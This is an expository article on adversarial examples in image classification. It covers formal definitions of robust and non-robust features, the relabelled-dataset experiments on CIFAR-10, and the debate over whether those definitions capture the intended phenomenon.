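# Robust and non-robust features: formal definitions and theoretical models

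## Adversarial examples and the claim that they exploit real patterns in data

In machine learning, a non-robust feature is a pattern in data that helps predict the correct label but that a tiny, deliberately chosen change to the input can reverse. A robust feature still helps predict the label after such a change. The distinction comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a trained classifier give a wrong answer. An influential explanation from 2019 is that classifiers make these errors because they have learned non-robust features, and that they learn these features because they help predict the correct label.

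### Classifiers, perturbations and norms

A classifier is a function that takes an input $x$, here an image written as a list of pixel values, and returns a label $y$ such as "cat" or "truck". The pairs $(x, y)$ come from a data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, an idealised source of all the labelled images the classifier could be given. The training set and the test set are separate samples from $\mathcal{D}$, and a classifier generalises if it does well on the test set, which is not used in training. Most of the experiments below use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so $x$ is a list of 3,072 numbers. Random guessing gets 10% of the labels right.

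Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the name "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change to an image that would make a network output a chosen label. For every network and every image they studied, they found such a change that was hard to see. Random noise does far less damage. A network still classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly after noise with a standard deviation of 1 had made them barely readable, whereas adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

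Researchers define "slightly altered" inputs by fixing a perturbation set $\Delta$, the set of changes $\delta$ that an adversary may add to an image. It usually contains every change whose size in a chosen norm is at most a budget $\varepsilon$. The two most common norms are the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the $\ell_2$ norm, which is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

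A four-pixel greyscale image might have the values 0.2, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, where 0 is black and 1 is white. Raising every pixel by 0.1 gives a change with $\ell_\infty$ size 0.1 and $\ell_2$ size $\sqrt{4 \times 0.1^2} = 0.2$. Raising only the first pixel, by 0.2, gives a change with the same $\ell_2$ size but an $\ell_\infty$ size of 0.2. An adversary limited to an $\ell_2$ size of 0.2 may make either change, while one limited to an $\ell_\infty$ size of 0.1 may make only the change to every pixel.

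In higher dimensions, a perturbation can use its whole $\ell_2$ budget while changing each coordinate only slightly. A budget of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image, spread evenly, moves each of the 3,072 numbers by about 0.009, a little over two of the 255 brightness steps in an eight-bit image file. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) justified the $\ell_\infty$ norm on the grounds that such files discard differences below 1/255, so a classifier should not respond to them. Budgets in practice are often several times larger than 1/255, and their only justification is that people still see the same object.

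### Two losses and two accuracies

Training means adjusting a network's parameters $\theta$ to make a loss small. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is a number that grows as the network's output for $x$ gets further from the correct label $y$. Standard training minimises the average loss on unmodified data:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big].$$

Adversarial training minimises the average loss after the worst allowed change to each input:

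$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

In both cases the training set stands in for $\mathcal{D}$. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made the second formula central to the subject. Its inner maximum is the problem of attacking a given network, and its outer minimum is the problem of training a network that withstands the attack. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the paper approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and moves the image back to the nearest allowed point whenever a step leaves the perturbation set. The network then trains on the resulting images.

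Standard accuracy is the share of test inputs a classifier labels correctly without an attack. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under the worst allowed attack. Experimenters can only report accuracy under the strongest attack they found, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure.

A network can have high standard accuracy and no robust accuracy. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) used standard and adversarial training on the same type of network with CIFAR-10. Standard training gave 95.25% standard accuracy, but robust accuracy was 4.49% against $\ell_2$ changes of size 0.25 and zero against size 0.5. Adversarial training at size 0.5 lowered standard accuracy to 90.83% and raised robust accuracy at that size to 70.90%.

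### Accidents or patterns

Researchers initially looked for a flaw in the network to explain adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that these examples occupy "pockets" of very low probability, which a test set almost never hits but which lie close to nearly every test image, much as rational numbers lie arbitrarily close to every real number. In *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin pointed out that this analogy doesn't explain why training should produce such a strange decision rule. They attributed the phenomenon to overfitting to quirks of the training sample.

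Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a simpler mechanism that does not depend on pockets. Suppose the output is a weighted sum $w^\top x$ over $n$ inputs, with weights of average magnitude $m$. Changing every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign increases the output by $\varepsilon m n$. The $\ell_\infty$ size of the change stays at $\varepsilon$ however large $n$ is, so with enough inputs, changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the output. In their experiment, this attack with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ raised the error of a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%.

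The arithmetic is correct and recurs in several theoretical models of non-robust features. But it shows only that a linear function with many weights is sensitive to small changes in its input. It doesn't show whether the weights the adversary exploits are useful on ordinary images.

An early finding was hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples are accidents. Szegedy and colleagues split a training set into two disjoint halves, trained a separate network on each, and found that adversarial examples made for one network often fooled the other. Quirks of one half should not reappear in a network trained only on the other. They concluded that overfitting could not fully explain adversarial examples.

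Ilyas and colleagues proposed that the overlap comes from the data. In their words, adversarial vulnerability is "a direct result of our models' sensitivity to well-generalizing features". Standard training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use any signal that predicts the label, whether or not people can perceive it. If some of these signals are faint, a small change to the input can reverse them and change the network's answer. This would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since two networks that learn from the same distribution will tend to pick up the same faint signals.

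In a later exchange, *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) described the contrast as two possible worlds. In "World 1", a network puts weight on a direction in its input that is unrelated to the class of natural images, and the adversary changes the input along that direction. In "World 2", the direction does carry information about the class. Better regularisation or more data might remove the vulnerability in World 1, but in World 2 even a network with no defects by the standards of ordinary training would still be vulnerable.

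### The relabelled dataset

A new network trained only on adversarial examples would learn different things in the two worlds, and Ilyas and colleagues tested this directly. They first trained a standard network on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they chose a target class $t$ and used PGD, with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, to find a nearby image that the network classified as $t$. They then labeled this new image $t$. To a person, the resulting dataset looks like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. Finally, they trained a new network on this dataset with standard training and tested it on the ordinary, correctly labeled test set.

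They chose the target $t$ in two ways. In one version, it was random, so an image's visible content gave the new network no information about its label. In the other, it was the next class in the list, so every cat was labeled "deer" and every deer was labeled "dog". They repeated both versions on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs grouped into nine broad animal classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
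|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed and relabelled, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed and relabelled, targets fixed by source class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new network's test accuracy was far above chance in every case. In World 1 it should have been near chance, because the network would have learned a direction with no bearing on natural images.

The 43.7% is the lower of the two CIFAR-10 results and the stronger evidence. With fixed targets, the visible content of the training images predicts the new labels very well, but those labels are always wrong. A network that learned only from what people can see would call an ordinary cat a deer and score close to zero on the true labels. When Ilyas and colleagues scored the same network against the shifted labels, it matched only 16.2% of them, so it had mostly learned from the perturbations even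 though an easier-looking rule was available. They also built the fixed-target dataset with an adversarially trained network instead of a standard one. Small changes to an image barely affect such a network's output, so the perturbations should contain little worth learning. As expected, accuracy was then only 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones.

The random-target result needs more caution, because a small perturbation can also carry a little of a robust pattern. Engstrom and colleagues gave a toy example in which a single feature equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the adversary can move it by at most 0.1, too little to reverse its sign. The assigned labels are also +1 and −1. If the labels are random, the average of label times feature is 0 before the attack and 0.1 after it, and a learner can use that small positive correlation to classify ordinary cats and dogs.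 If the labels are swapped instead, the average goes from −1 to −0.9, so a learner that relies on the feature would still misclassify ordinary cats and dogs.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this leak by training a linear classifier on the relabelled data using only ten features that he could certify as robust. With random targets, it reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set, which he regarded as a weak lower bound on the leak. With fixed targets, it reached 6.81%, which is below chance. Some of the 63.3% accuracy with random targets therefore comes from robust patterns, but there is no sign that any of the 43.7% with fixed targets does.

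The experiment has replicated well. Goh and Preetum Nakkiran each reimplemented it from scratch, and according to Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, both were sceptical at first. The size of the effect varies with the attack. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, used fixed targets and a larger $\ell_2$ budget of 2.5, and accuracy was 33.2% on the true labels and 27.3% on the shifted ones. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, it was 23.7% on the true labels and 40.4% on the shifted ones. With both attacks the new network learned something real from the perturbations, but with the $\ell_\infty$ attack it relied more on the visible content.

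### Other causes of vulnerability

Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that every adversarial example works this way, and Nakkiran showed that some do not. He modified PGD to find changes that fooled one network but not ten others trained on the same data. His $\ell_2$ attacks succeeded 99.3% of the time on the target network but only 1.7% of the time on a newly trained one, compared with 82.5% for ordinary PGD. When he ran the relabelling experiment on these perturbations, accuracy on the true labels fell to 2.8%, so they contained nothing another network could learn.

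He also built a dataset in which the vulnerability does not come from faint signals. The images are all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule can still separate the black images from the white ones after any $\ell_\infty$ change of up to 0.9. But when he trained a large network until it had memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to alter its answer on almost every test image.

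Both camps accept that adversarial examples of each kind exist, so the remaining question is how common each kind is. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, reproduced the relabelling result and then estimated the proportions. They checked whether a perturbation made for one network also shifted the average output of four others that differed only in their random initialization. On CIFAR-10, a sizeable share of the successful attacks with very small perturbation budgets hardly changed that average, while most attacks above a certain budget changed it substantially. The measure assumes that separately trained networks learn similar decision rules, which the researchers expect to be false for some architectures and datasets.

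### What a definition has to supply

The argument from the relabelled dataset is that the new network must have learned non-robust patterns, because the perturbations were too small to alter the robust ones. Goh's measurement shows that this reasoning can fail when the targets are random. Whether it holds depends on what counts as a pattern, which changes the adversary may make, and how much predictive value must survive them. "Robust" and "non-robust" therefore need a test that doesn't depend on what people notice. Ilyas and colleagues based theirs on how well a pattern correlates with the label before and after the worst allowed change.

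A test of that kind can classify patterns, but it doesn't show why a network learns the fragile ones. In the fixed-target experiment on CIFAR-10, a visible rule fitted the new network's training labels well, yet the network mostly learned something else. Explaining this requires a model of both the data and the training process, simple enough that one can prove which patterns a network will learn under standard training.

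## Measuring a feature by its correlation with the label, before and after attack

Ilyas and colleagues use "feature" in a very broad sense, for any function $f$ that takes an input $x$ and returns a real number. The brightness of one pixel is a feature, and so is a score for how furry an image looks or the output of a neuron deep inside a network. Their definitions are for two classes, with labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and they assume that every feature has mean zero and unit variance:

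$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)] = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}[f(x)^2] = 1.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over labelled inputs $(x,y)$ from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation puts any non-constant feature into this form. Without this step, multiplying a feature by ten would make it look ten times as useful.

### Usefulness and robust usefulness

The usefulness of a feature is the average of label times feature value:

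$$\rho(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\big].$$

The product $y\cdot f(x)$ is positive when the feature has the same sign as the label, so $\rho$ is large when the feature tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. The scaling keeps $\rho$ between −1 and 1. If the classes are equally common, $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the feature and the label. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature "$\rho$-useful" if this average is at least some positive number $\rho$. If the average is negative, the reversed feature $-f$ is useful.

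Robust usefulness is the same average after an adversary has changed each input:

$$\gamma(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta} \, y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big].$$

The infimum, $\inf$, is the lowest value that the product can reach or approach as $\delta$ ranges over the perturbation set $\Delta$. It corresponds to the allowed change that pushes the feature furthest towards the wrong class. A feature is "$\gamma$-robustly useful" if the average of this lowest value over the labelled inputs is at least some positive $\gamma$.

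The infimum has to be inside the average so that the adversary can choose a different change $\delta$ for each input, pushing cats one way and dogs the other. If it were outside, the adversary would have to add the same $\delta$ to every input. With equally common classes, that would not change a linear feature's usefulness, because a shift that hurts one class helps the other by the same amount.

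The attacker can always leave the input unchanged, so $\gamma$ is never larger than $\rho$. But $\gamma$ can be far below −1, because the feature is not rescaled after the attack.

A useful, non-robust feature is one whose $\rho$ is "bounded away from zero" but which is not $\gamma$-robustly useful for any $\gamma\ge 0$. It clearly predicts the label on ordinary inputs, but on attacked inputs its correlation with the label is negative. Ilyas and colleagues give no number for how large $\rho$ must be. Only the sign of the correlation under attack matters for robustness, so a feature whose usefulness drops from 0.9 to 0.01 under attack still counts as robust.

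### Why standard training ignores robustness

In this framework a classifier computes a weighted sum of features and returns its sign:

$$C(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\Big(b + \sum_{f\in F} w_f\, f(x)\Big).$$

Here $F$ is the set of features the classifier uses, $w_f$ is the weight on feature $f$, and $b$ is a constant. A deep network fits this description because its last layer computes weighted sums of the second-to-last layer's outputs. Ilyas and colleagues therefore treat those outputs as the network's features.

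The simplest loss for such a classifier is minus the average of the label times the weighted sum. Multiplying it out gives

$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[y\Big(b+\sum_{f\in F} w_f f(x)\Big)\Big] = -b\,\mathbb{E}[y] - \sum_{f\in F} w_f\,\rho(f).$$

This loss depends on each feature only through its usefulness $\rho$, so $\gamma$ does not appear. The loss can fall without limit as the weights grow, so their size must be restricted. If the sum of the squared weights is fixed, the best weight for each feature is proportional to its $\rho$. Two equally useful features then get equal weights, even if a tiny perturbation can reverse only one of them.

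For the losses used in practice, $\rho$ is not quite all that matters. The logistic loss, for example, depends on the full distribution of the product of the label and the weighted sum, not just its average. But any standard loss is still an average over unmodified inputs, so it doesn't penalize what a feature does at $x+\delta$.

### Robust usefulness of a linear feature

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, showed that computing $\gamma$ for a linear feature takes only a few lines of algebra. Suppose the inputs have mean zero, and let $a$ be a list of weights, one for each input coordinate. The linear feature with these weights is

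$$f(x) = \frac{a^\top x}{\|a\|_\Sigma}, \qquad \|a\|_\Sigma = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(a^\top x)^2\big]}.$$

The denominator is the root mean square of the weighted sum $a^\top x$, and dividing by it gives the feature unit variance. If the adversary may make any change of size at most $\varepsilon$ in some norm, then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\gamma(f) &= \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] \\
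&= \mathbb{E}\Big[y f(x) + \inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,\frac{a^\top\delta}{\|a\|_\Sigma}\Big] \\
&= \mathbb{E}[y f(x)] + \frac{\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} a^\top\delta}{\|a\|_\Sigma} \\
&= \rho(f) - \varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line holds because $f$ is linear, so $f(x+\delta)=f(x)+f(\delta)$, and $yf(x)$ does not depend on $\delta$. The label $y$ disappears from the infimum in the third line because an adversary that may add $\delta$ may also add $-\delta$, so the worst shift is equally large for both classes. The last line uses the dual norm $\|a\|_*$, which is the largest value of $a^\top\delta$ over all $\delta$ of size 1.

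For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the dual norm is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the worst attack is the sign-based one that Goodfellow and colleagues used on linear classifiers. The $\ell_2$ norm is its own dual.

The term that the attack subtracts measures how far the adversary can move the weighted sum, relative to the sum's typical size. It doesn't depend on the labels, so a direction along which the data hardly vary is fragile however well it separates the classes. Goh used the formula to plot usefulness against robustness for CIFAR-10 trucks and frogs under an $\ell_2$ attack. His features were the singular vectors of the data, a set of perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. Patterns that alternate rapidly from pixel to pixel were both less useful and less robust. None of the directions stood out as useful and non-robust, so he combined several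 to build such features.

The formula also gives a simple test for the sign of $\gamma$. Writing $\mu = \mathbb{E}[yx]$ for the average of label times input, the usefulness is $a^\top\mu/\|a\|_\Sigma$, so

$$\gamma(f) = \frac{a^\top\mu - \varepsilon\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}.$$

The denominator is positive, so it doesn't affect the sign. For a feature that is a single coordinate $x_i$, with its sign flipped if necessary to make it useful, $\gamma$ is negative exactly when $|\mu_i| < \varepsilon$. Noise in the coordinate affects how useful it is but not whether it is robust. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) uses nearly the same condition, defining a coordinate as non-robust when $|\mu_i|\le\varepsilon$. This definition doesn't require the coordinate to be useful, so it also counts a coordinate that carries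 no information about the label as non-robust.

### An example with two coordinates

Suppose an input has two coordinates and the classes are equally common. Coordinate $x_1$ equals the label $y$ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. Coordinate $x_2$ equals $0.1y$ plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.05, so its signal is smaller but less noisy relative to its size. The adversary may change each coordinate by up to $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

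| | $x_1$ (large, noisy) | $x_2$ (faint, clean) |
|---|---|---|
| Root mean square | $\sqrt{1^2+1^2} = 1.41$ | $\sqrt{0.1^2+0.05^2} = 0.112$ |
| Usefulness $\rho$ | $1/1.41 = 0.71$ | $0.1/0.112 = 0.89$ |
| Reduction from the attack | $0.2/1.41 = 0.14$ | $0.2/0.112 = 1.79$ |
| Robust usefulness $\gamma$ | 0.57 | −0.89 |

The faint coordinate, $x_2$, is more useful than $x_1$, and it is non-robust. Its class means are only 0.1 from zero, but that is twice the standard deviation of its noise, whereas the class means of $x_1$ are one standard deviation from zero. The attack moves a typical $x_2$ value in class $+1$ from 0.1 to −0.1, the typical value for class $-1$. It moves a typical $x_1$ value in the same class only from 1 to 0.8.

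We train a classifier on the two coordinates, each scaled to unit variance, using the linear loss above and holding the sum of squared weights fixed. The weights are in the ratio 0.71 to 0.89, so the classifier relies more on $x_2$. It labels 97.9% of unmodified inputs correctly but only 26.6% of attacked ones.

Under the adversarial loss, the best weight on $x_2$ is instead zero. An $\ell_\infty$ adversary can change each coordinate separately, so the effects on the weighted sum add up. A positive weight $w$ on the scaled $x_2$ changes the average of label times weighted sum by $-0.89w$. A negative weight $-w$ changes it by $-(0.89+1.79)w = -2.68w$, which is worse because the weighted feature is negatively correlated with the label even before the attack. The classifier that uses only $x_1$ has a standard accuracy of 84.1% and a robust accuracy of 78.8%. Adversarial training therefore lowers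 standard accuracy by 14 percentage points and raises robust accuracy by 52.

This calculation assumes that the learner anticipates the adversary's response to its weights. Balcan and colleagues studied a game in which the two sides take turns instead. The adversary attacks the current linear classifier, the learner retrains completely on the attacked data, and the cycle repeats. If the weight on $x_2$ is positive, the attack moves the class means of $x_2$ from $0.1y$ to $-0.1y$, and the retrained classifier gives it a negative weight. The next attack then moves the means to $0.3y$, and the weight becomes positive again. They proved that, for any noise distribution, the weight on a non-robust coordinate can never keep the same sign in consecutive rounds. They also proved that the classifier never converges when there are enough non-robust coordinates and the penalty on large weights is strong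 enough. At the equilibrium of the game, where neither side can gain by changing its move, all the weights on non-robust coordinates are zero.

### Accuracy instead of correlation

Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, replaced the average of $y\cdot f(x)$ with an accuracy. They classified inputs by the sign of the feature and measured the share labeled correctly, first without an attack and then under the worst allowed one. A feature is useful if it does better than always guessing the more common label, and non-robust if its accuracy under attack is zero or very close to zero. They needed definitions that would also work for more than two classes, and applied them to features they extracted from a mathematical approximation of a trained network.

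In the example, $x_1$ is robust by this standard, since its accuracy falls only from 84% to 79%. The accuracy of $x_2$ falls from 98% to 2.3%, so it is non-robust if 2.3% counts as very close to zero.

The two definitions can classify the same feature differently, though. If the noise in $x_2$ rises from 0.05 to 0.2 while its class means stay at ±0.1, its usefulness is 0.45 and its robust usefulness is −0.45, so it is non-robust by Ilyas and colleagues' definition. The attack lowers its accuracy from 69% to 31%, which is below chance but well above zero. Tsilivis and Kempe count a feature as robust if its accuracy under attack is "bounded away from zero", so this coordinate is robust by their definition.

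The two measures can also disagree in the other direction, because a few extreme values can dominate an average. For example, a coordinate might equal $0.1y$ on 99% of inputs and $20y$ on the remaining 1%. The attack reverses its sign on the 99%, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 1%, but the rare large values keep its robust usefulness positive, at 0.05. Accuracy better reflects what an adversary can do to this feature.

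The accuracy-based definition has not replaced the original. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues, 2023), a set of lecture notes that Tsilivis and Kempe themselves co-wrote, defines both properties by correlation again.

The correlation definition can also handle more than two classes. Crawford and colleagues let a feature return one number per class and define usefulness as the average of the number for the true class. Without centring, a feature that returned 1 for every class would have a usefulness of 1 on any data. In this version, an attack reduces robust usefulness only if it lowers the number for the true class. An attack that only raises a wrong class's number above the true class's number changes the predicted label but leaves $\gamma$ unchanged. Such an attack does affect the multi-class version of Tsilivis and Kempe, which depends on which number is largest.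 *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) defines useful features one class at a time, and describes a non-robust feature as one that a tiny perturbation can easily switch from being correlated with one class to being correlated with another. With two classes, this again makes $x_1$ robust and $x_2$ non-robust.

### Whole representations

Robustness can also be defined for the whole collection of features a network computes. *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2020) defines a representation as a function $r$ that maps an input to a point in a lower-dimensional space. A representation is useful if some function of that point has a positive average product with the label. It is robust if, for some function, this average stays positive under attack. It is non-robust if it is useful but not robust.

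If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two coordinates of a longer input, each is a one-dimensional representation. Coordinate $x_1$ is robust because its own value stays positively correlated with the label under attack. Coordinate $x_2$ is non-robust because no function of it does. To see why, suppose the adversary lowers $x_2$ by 0.1 for every input of class $+1$ and raises it by 0.1 for every input of class $-1$. The attacked values then have the same distribution in both classes, so any function of them has the same average in both, and its average product with the label is zero. The worst allowed attack makes this average product zero or lower.

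The pair $(x_1, x_2)$, on the other hand, is a robust representation, because a function of it can return $x_1$ and ignore $x_2$. Yet the classifier that standard training produced from this pair was correct on only 26.6% of attacked inputs. Robustness in this sense means only that some function of the representation withstands the attack, and standard training may well find a different function.

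### Predictiveness and movement

Another approach is to measure how far a feature moves under attack, whether or not the movement is towards the wrong class. Zhang, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data*, give a feature two scores:

$$\rho_l = \inf_g \mathbb{E}\big[l(g(f(x)),y)\big], \qquad \gamma_d = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} d\big(f(x'),f(x)\big)\Big].$$

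The score $\rho_l$ is the lowest average loss $l$ that any function $g$ can achieve using only the feature. The score $\gamma_d$ is the average of the largest distance $d$ that an attack can move the feature, where $\sup$ means the highest value that the distance can reach or approach. Lower is better for both, unlike the correlation-based $\rho$ and $\gamma$, where higher is better. The definition ranks features but sets no cut-off between robust and non-robust ones.

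If the loss is the share of wrong answers and the distance is the absolute difference, $x_1$ has $\rho_l = 0.16$ and $x_2$ has $\rho_l = 0.02$. Both have $\gamma_d = 0.2$, because the adversary can move either coordinate by that amount. So $x_2$ is the better feature, since it is more predictive and equally stable, whereas correlation gives the opposite ranking. If both coordinates are first scaled to unit variance, as Ilyas and colleagues do, $\gamma_d$ becomes 0.14 for $x_1$ and 1.79 for $x_2$, while $\rho_l$ does not change because $g$ can undo the scaling. $x_2$ is then still more predictive but far less stable. Zhang and colleagues do not include this scaling in their definition, so the comparison depends on the units used to measure the features.

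*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) also uses movement, which is the natural choice there because the model has to reproduce its own input, so any movement in a feature's value is an error. A feature is non-robust if it is so sensitive to an attack that its value no longer approximates the original. By that wording, $x_2$ is non-robust because it typically goes from 0.1 to −0.1, while $x_1$ only goes from 1 to 0.8.

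In classification, whether a feature is robust depends on its usefulness as well as its movement. For a linear feature with unit variance, Goh's formula subtracts exactly $\gamma_d$, so robust usefulness is usefulness minus movement. A feature that moves by 0.5 is robust if its usefulness is 0.9 and non-robust if its usefulness is 0.3.

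## How the verdict depends on the choice of features, scaling and labels

A linear feature can be useful because of one part of the input and change under attack because of another. It can therefore count as useful and non-robust without containing any fragile signal about the label. Goh built useful, non-robust features from the truck and frog images of CIFAR-10 in two ways, only one of which produces the kind of feature that Ilyas and colleagues meant.

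### Sums and mixtures

In one method, Goh discarded every singular vector above a robustness threshold, flipped the signs of the others where necessary so that they pointed towards the correct class, and summed them. Each of these fragile directions predicts the label only weakly, but if their noise is largely independent, it partly cancels in the sum while the signal accumulates.

A sum of weakly predictive features can predict the label well and still be fragile. In one example, an input has 400 coordinates, each equal to $0.1y$ plus independent noise with standard deviation 1, and an adversary can change each coordinate by 0.2. A single coordinate has a usefulness of 0.10 and a robust usefulness of −0.10. The sum of all 400 has class means of ±40 and noise with standard deviation 20, so its usefulness is 0.89. The attack moves the sum by 80, so its robust usefulness is −0.89.

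Goh's other method combines a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. In the earlier example, coordinate $x_1$ equals the label plus noise with standard deviation 1, and has a usefulness of 0.71 and a robust usefulness of 0.57. If $x_3$ is pure noise with standard deviation 0.01, the feature $x_1 + 10x_3$ still has a usefulness of 0.71, because the added term is tiny on ordinary inputs. But the attack can move this feature by $0.2\times(1+10) = 2.2$, more than twice the class mean of 1, so its robust usefulness falls to −0.85.

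This mixture meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, but all of its usefulness comes from $x_1$ and nearly all of its fragility comes from $x_3$. A classifier that relies on it belongs to World 1, where a network puts weight on a direction unrelated to the class, but Ilyas and colleagues wanted to describe World 2. Any dataset with a robust, useful feature and a direction along which the inputs hardly vary has such a mixture, so the existence of useful, non-robust features in the formal sense is weak evidence for anything. Goh called this a flaw in the definition.

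### Does the relabelling experiment rule out mixtures?

Engstrom and colleagues, the same team as Ilyas and colleagues, agreed that the definition allows mixtures but argued that the relabelling experiment with fixed targets rules them out. If the original network had relied on a mixture, the attack would have flipped only the mixture's useless part. A new network would then have learned to associate the robust part with the wrong label and failed on the test set.

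We can check the argument on the toy mixture by giving every input the opposite label $t=-y$ and moving both coordinates by 0.2 towards $t$. Then $x_1$ averages $-0.8t$, while $x_3$ averages $0.2t$, which is twenty times its noise. The best linear classifier on these two coordinates relies almost entirely on $x_3$ and labels 48% of ordinary inputs correctly, slightly below chance, which is consistent with the reply so far.

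The relabelling test is unreliable for a learner that cannot weigh the two coordinates separately. Suppose the learner receives only the sum $x_1+10x_3$. This sum averages $1.2t$ on the relabelled data, so the learner gives it a positive weight and is then right on 84% of ordinary inputs. The learner therefore passes the test even though the data contain no useful fragile signal.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, raised a related objection to the experiment itself. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for two passes through the data, reaching 63.1% accuracy on the test set. He then kept only the 18,768 training images that the network misclassified and labelled them with its wrong predictions, without perturbing the images. A new network trained on this set scored 49.7% on the correctly labelled test set. Wallace concluded that relabelling is a form of distillation,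 in which one network learns to imitate another, and that it does not require perturbations.

Engstrom and colleagues answered that a network can only score well by imitation if the features it picks up are useful, which was their original claim. The mixture is a counterexample when the learner cannot separate its useful and useless parts. Their other evidence is stronger. Nakkiran's non-transferable perturbations also produced images whose labels matched the original network's output, but a new network learned nothing from them, so agreement with the original network is not enough for learning. Ilyas and colleagues also trained five different architectures on fixed-target data made with a single network. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that scored best on the ordinary test set. Mixtures could explain this only if different architectures bundled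 the same useful and useless patterns together and could not separate them. That is possible, but shared fragile signals are a simpler explanation.

Goh's below-chance score from certified robust features also supports one step of the reply, since such a score would be expected if robust patterns in the fixed-target data point to the wrong class.

None of this fixes the definition. Ilyas and colleagues conceded that their experiments support "a stronger, more fine-grained statement than our formal definitions are able to express". The two scores that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025 don't fix it either. The mixture is as predictive as $x_1$ but moves eleven times as far, so the scores again make it look like a predictive but unstable pattern.

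Crawford and colleagues' measure, which is based on the average output of separately trained networks, does better. If each network put a different random weight on $x_3$, those weights would roughly cancel in the average, and an attack through $x_3$ would be classed as a defect of one network. On CIFAR-10, a new network trained on images with ordinary fixed-target perturbations scored 33.4% on the true labels, compared with 7.8% when the perturbations were built not to affect the other networks. These non-transferable perturbations were also fragile. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, the attacked network returned to the original label on 85.7% of the non-transferable examples, whereas 95.1% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the target label. A mixture that every network learned in the same way would still pass this test.

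### One classifier, several sets of features

The same classifier can often be written in terms of different features, and they need not have the same robustness. Let

$$g_1 = x_1 + 10x_3, \qquad g_2 = x_1 - 10x_3.$$

The features $g_1$ and $g_2$ each have a usefulness of 0.71 and a robust usefulness of −0.85. But $g_1+g_2 = 2x_1$, so a classifier that weights them equally makes the same decisions as one that uses $x_1$ alone, and has the same robust accuracy of 78.8%. A robust classifier can therefore be made entirely of non-robust features. This is possible because robust usefulness measures each feature under its own worst attack, while an adversary attacking the classifier has to choose one change for both features. Lowering $g_1$ as far as possible means lowering $x_3$, which raises $g_2$.

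This matters for real networks because their features may overlap in similar ways. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesizes that many non-robust features respond to small, highly predictive parts of robust ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, these non-robust features are parts of the patterns people see, and the verdict depends on whether one scores the parts or the whole pattern.

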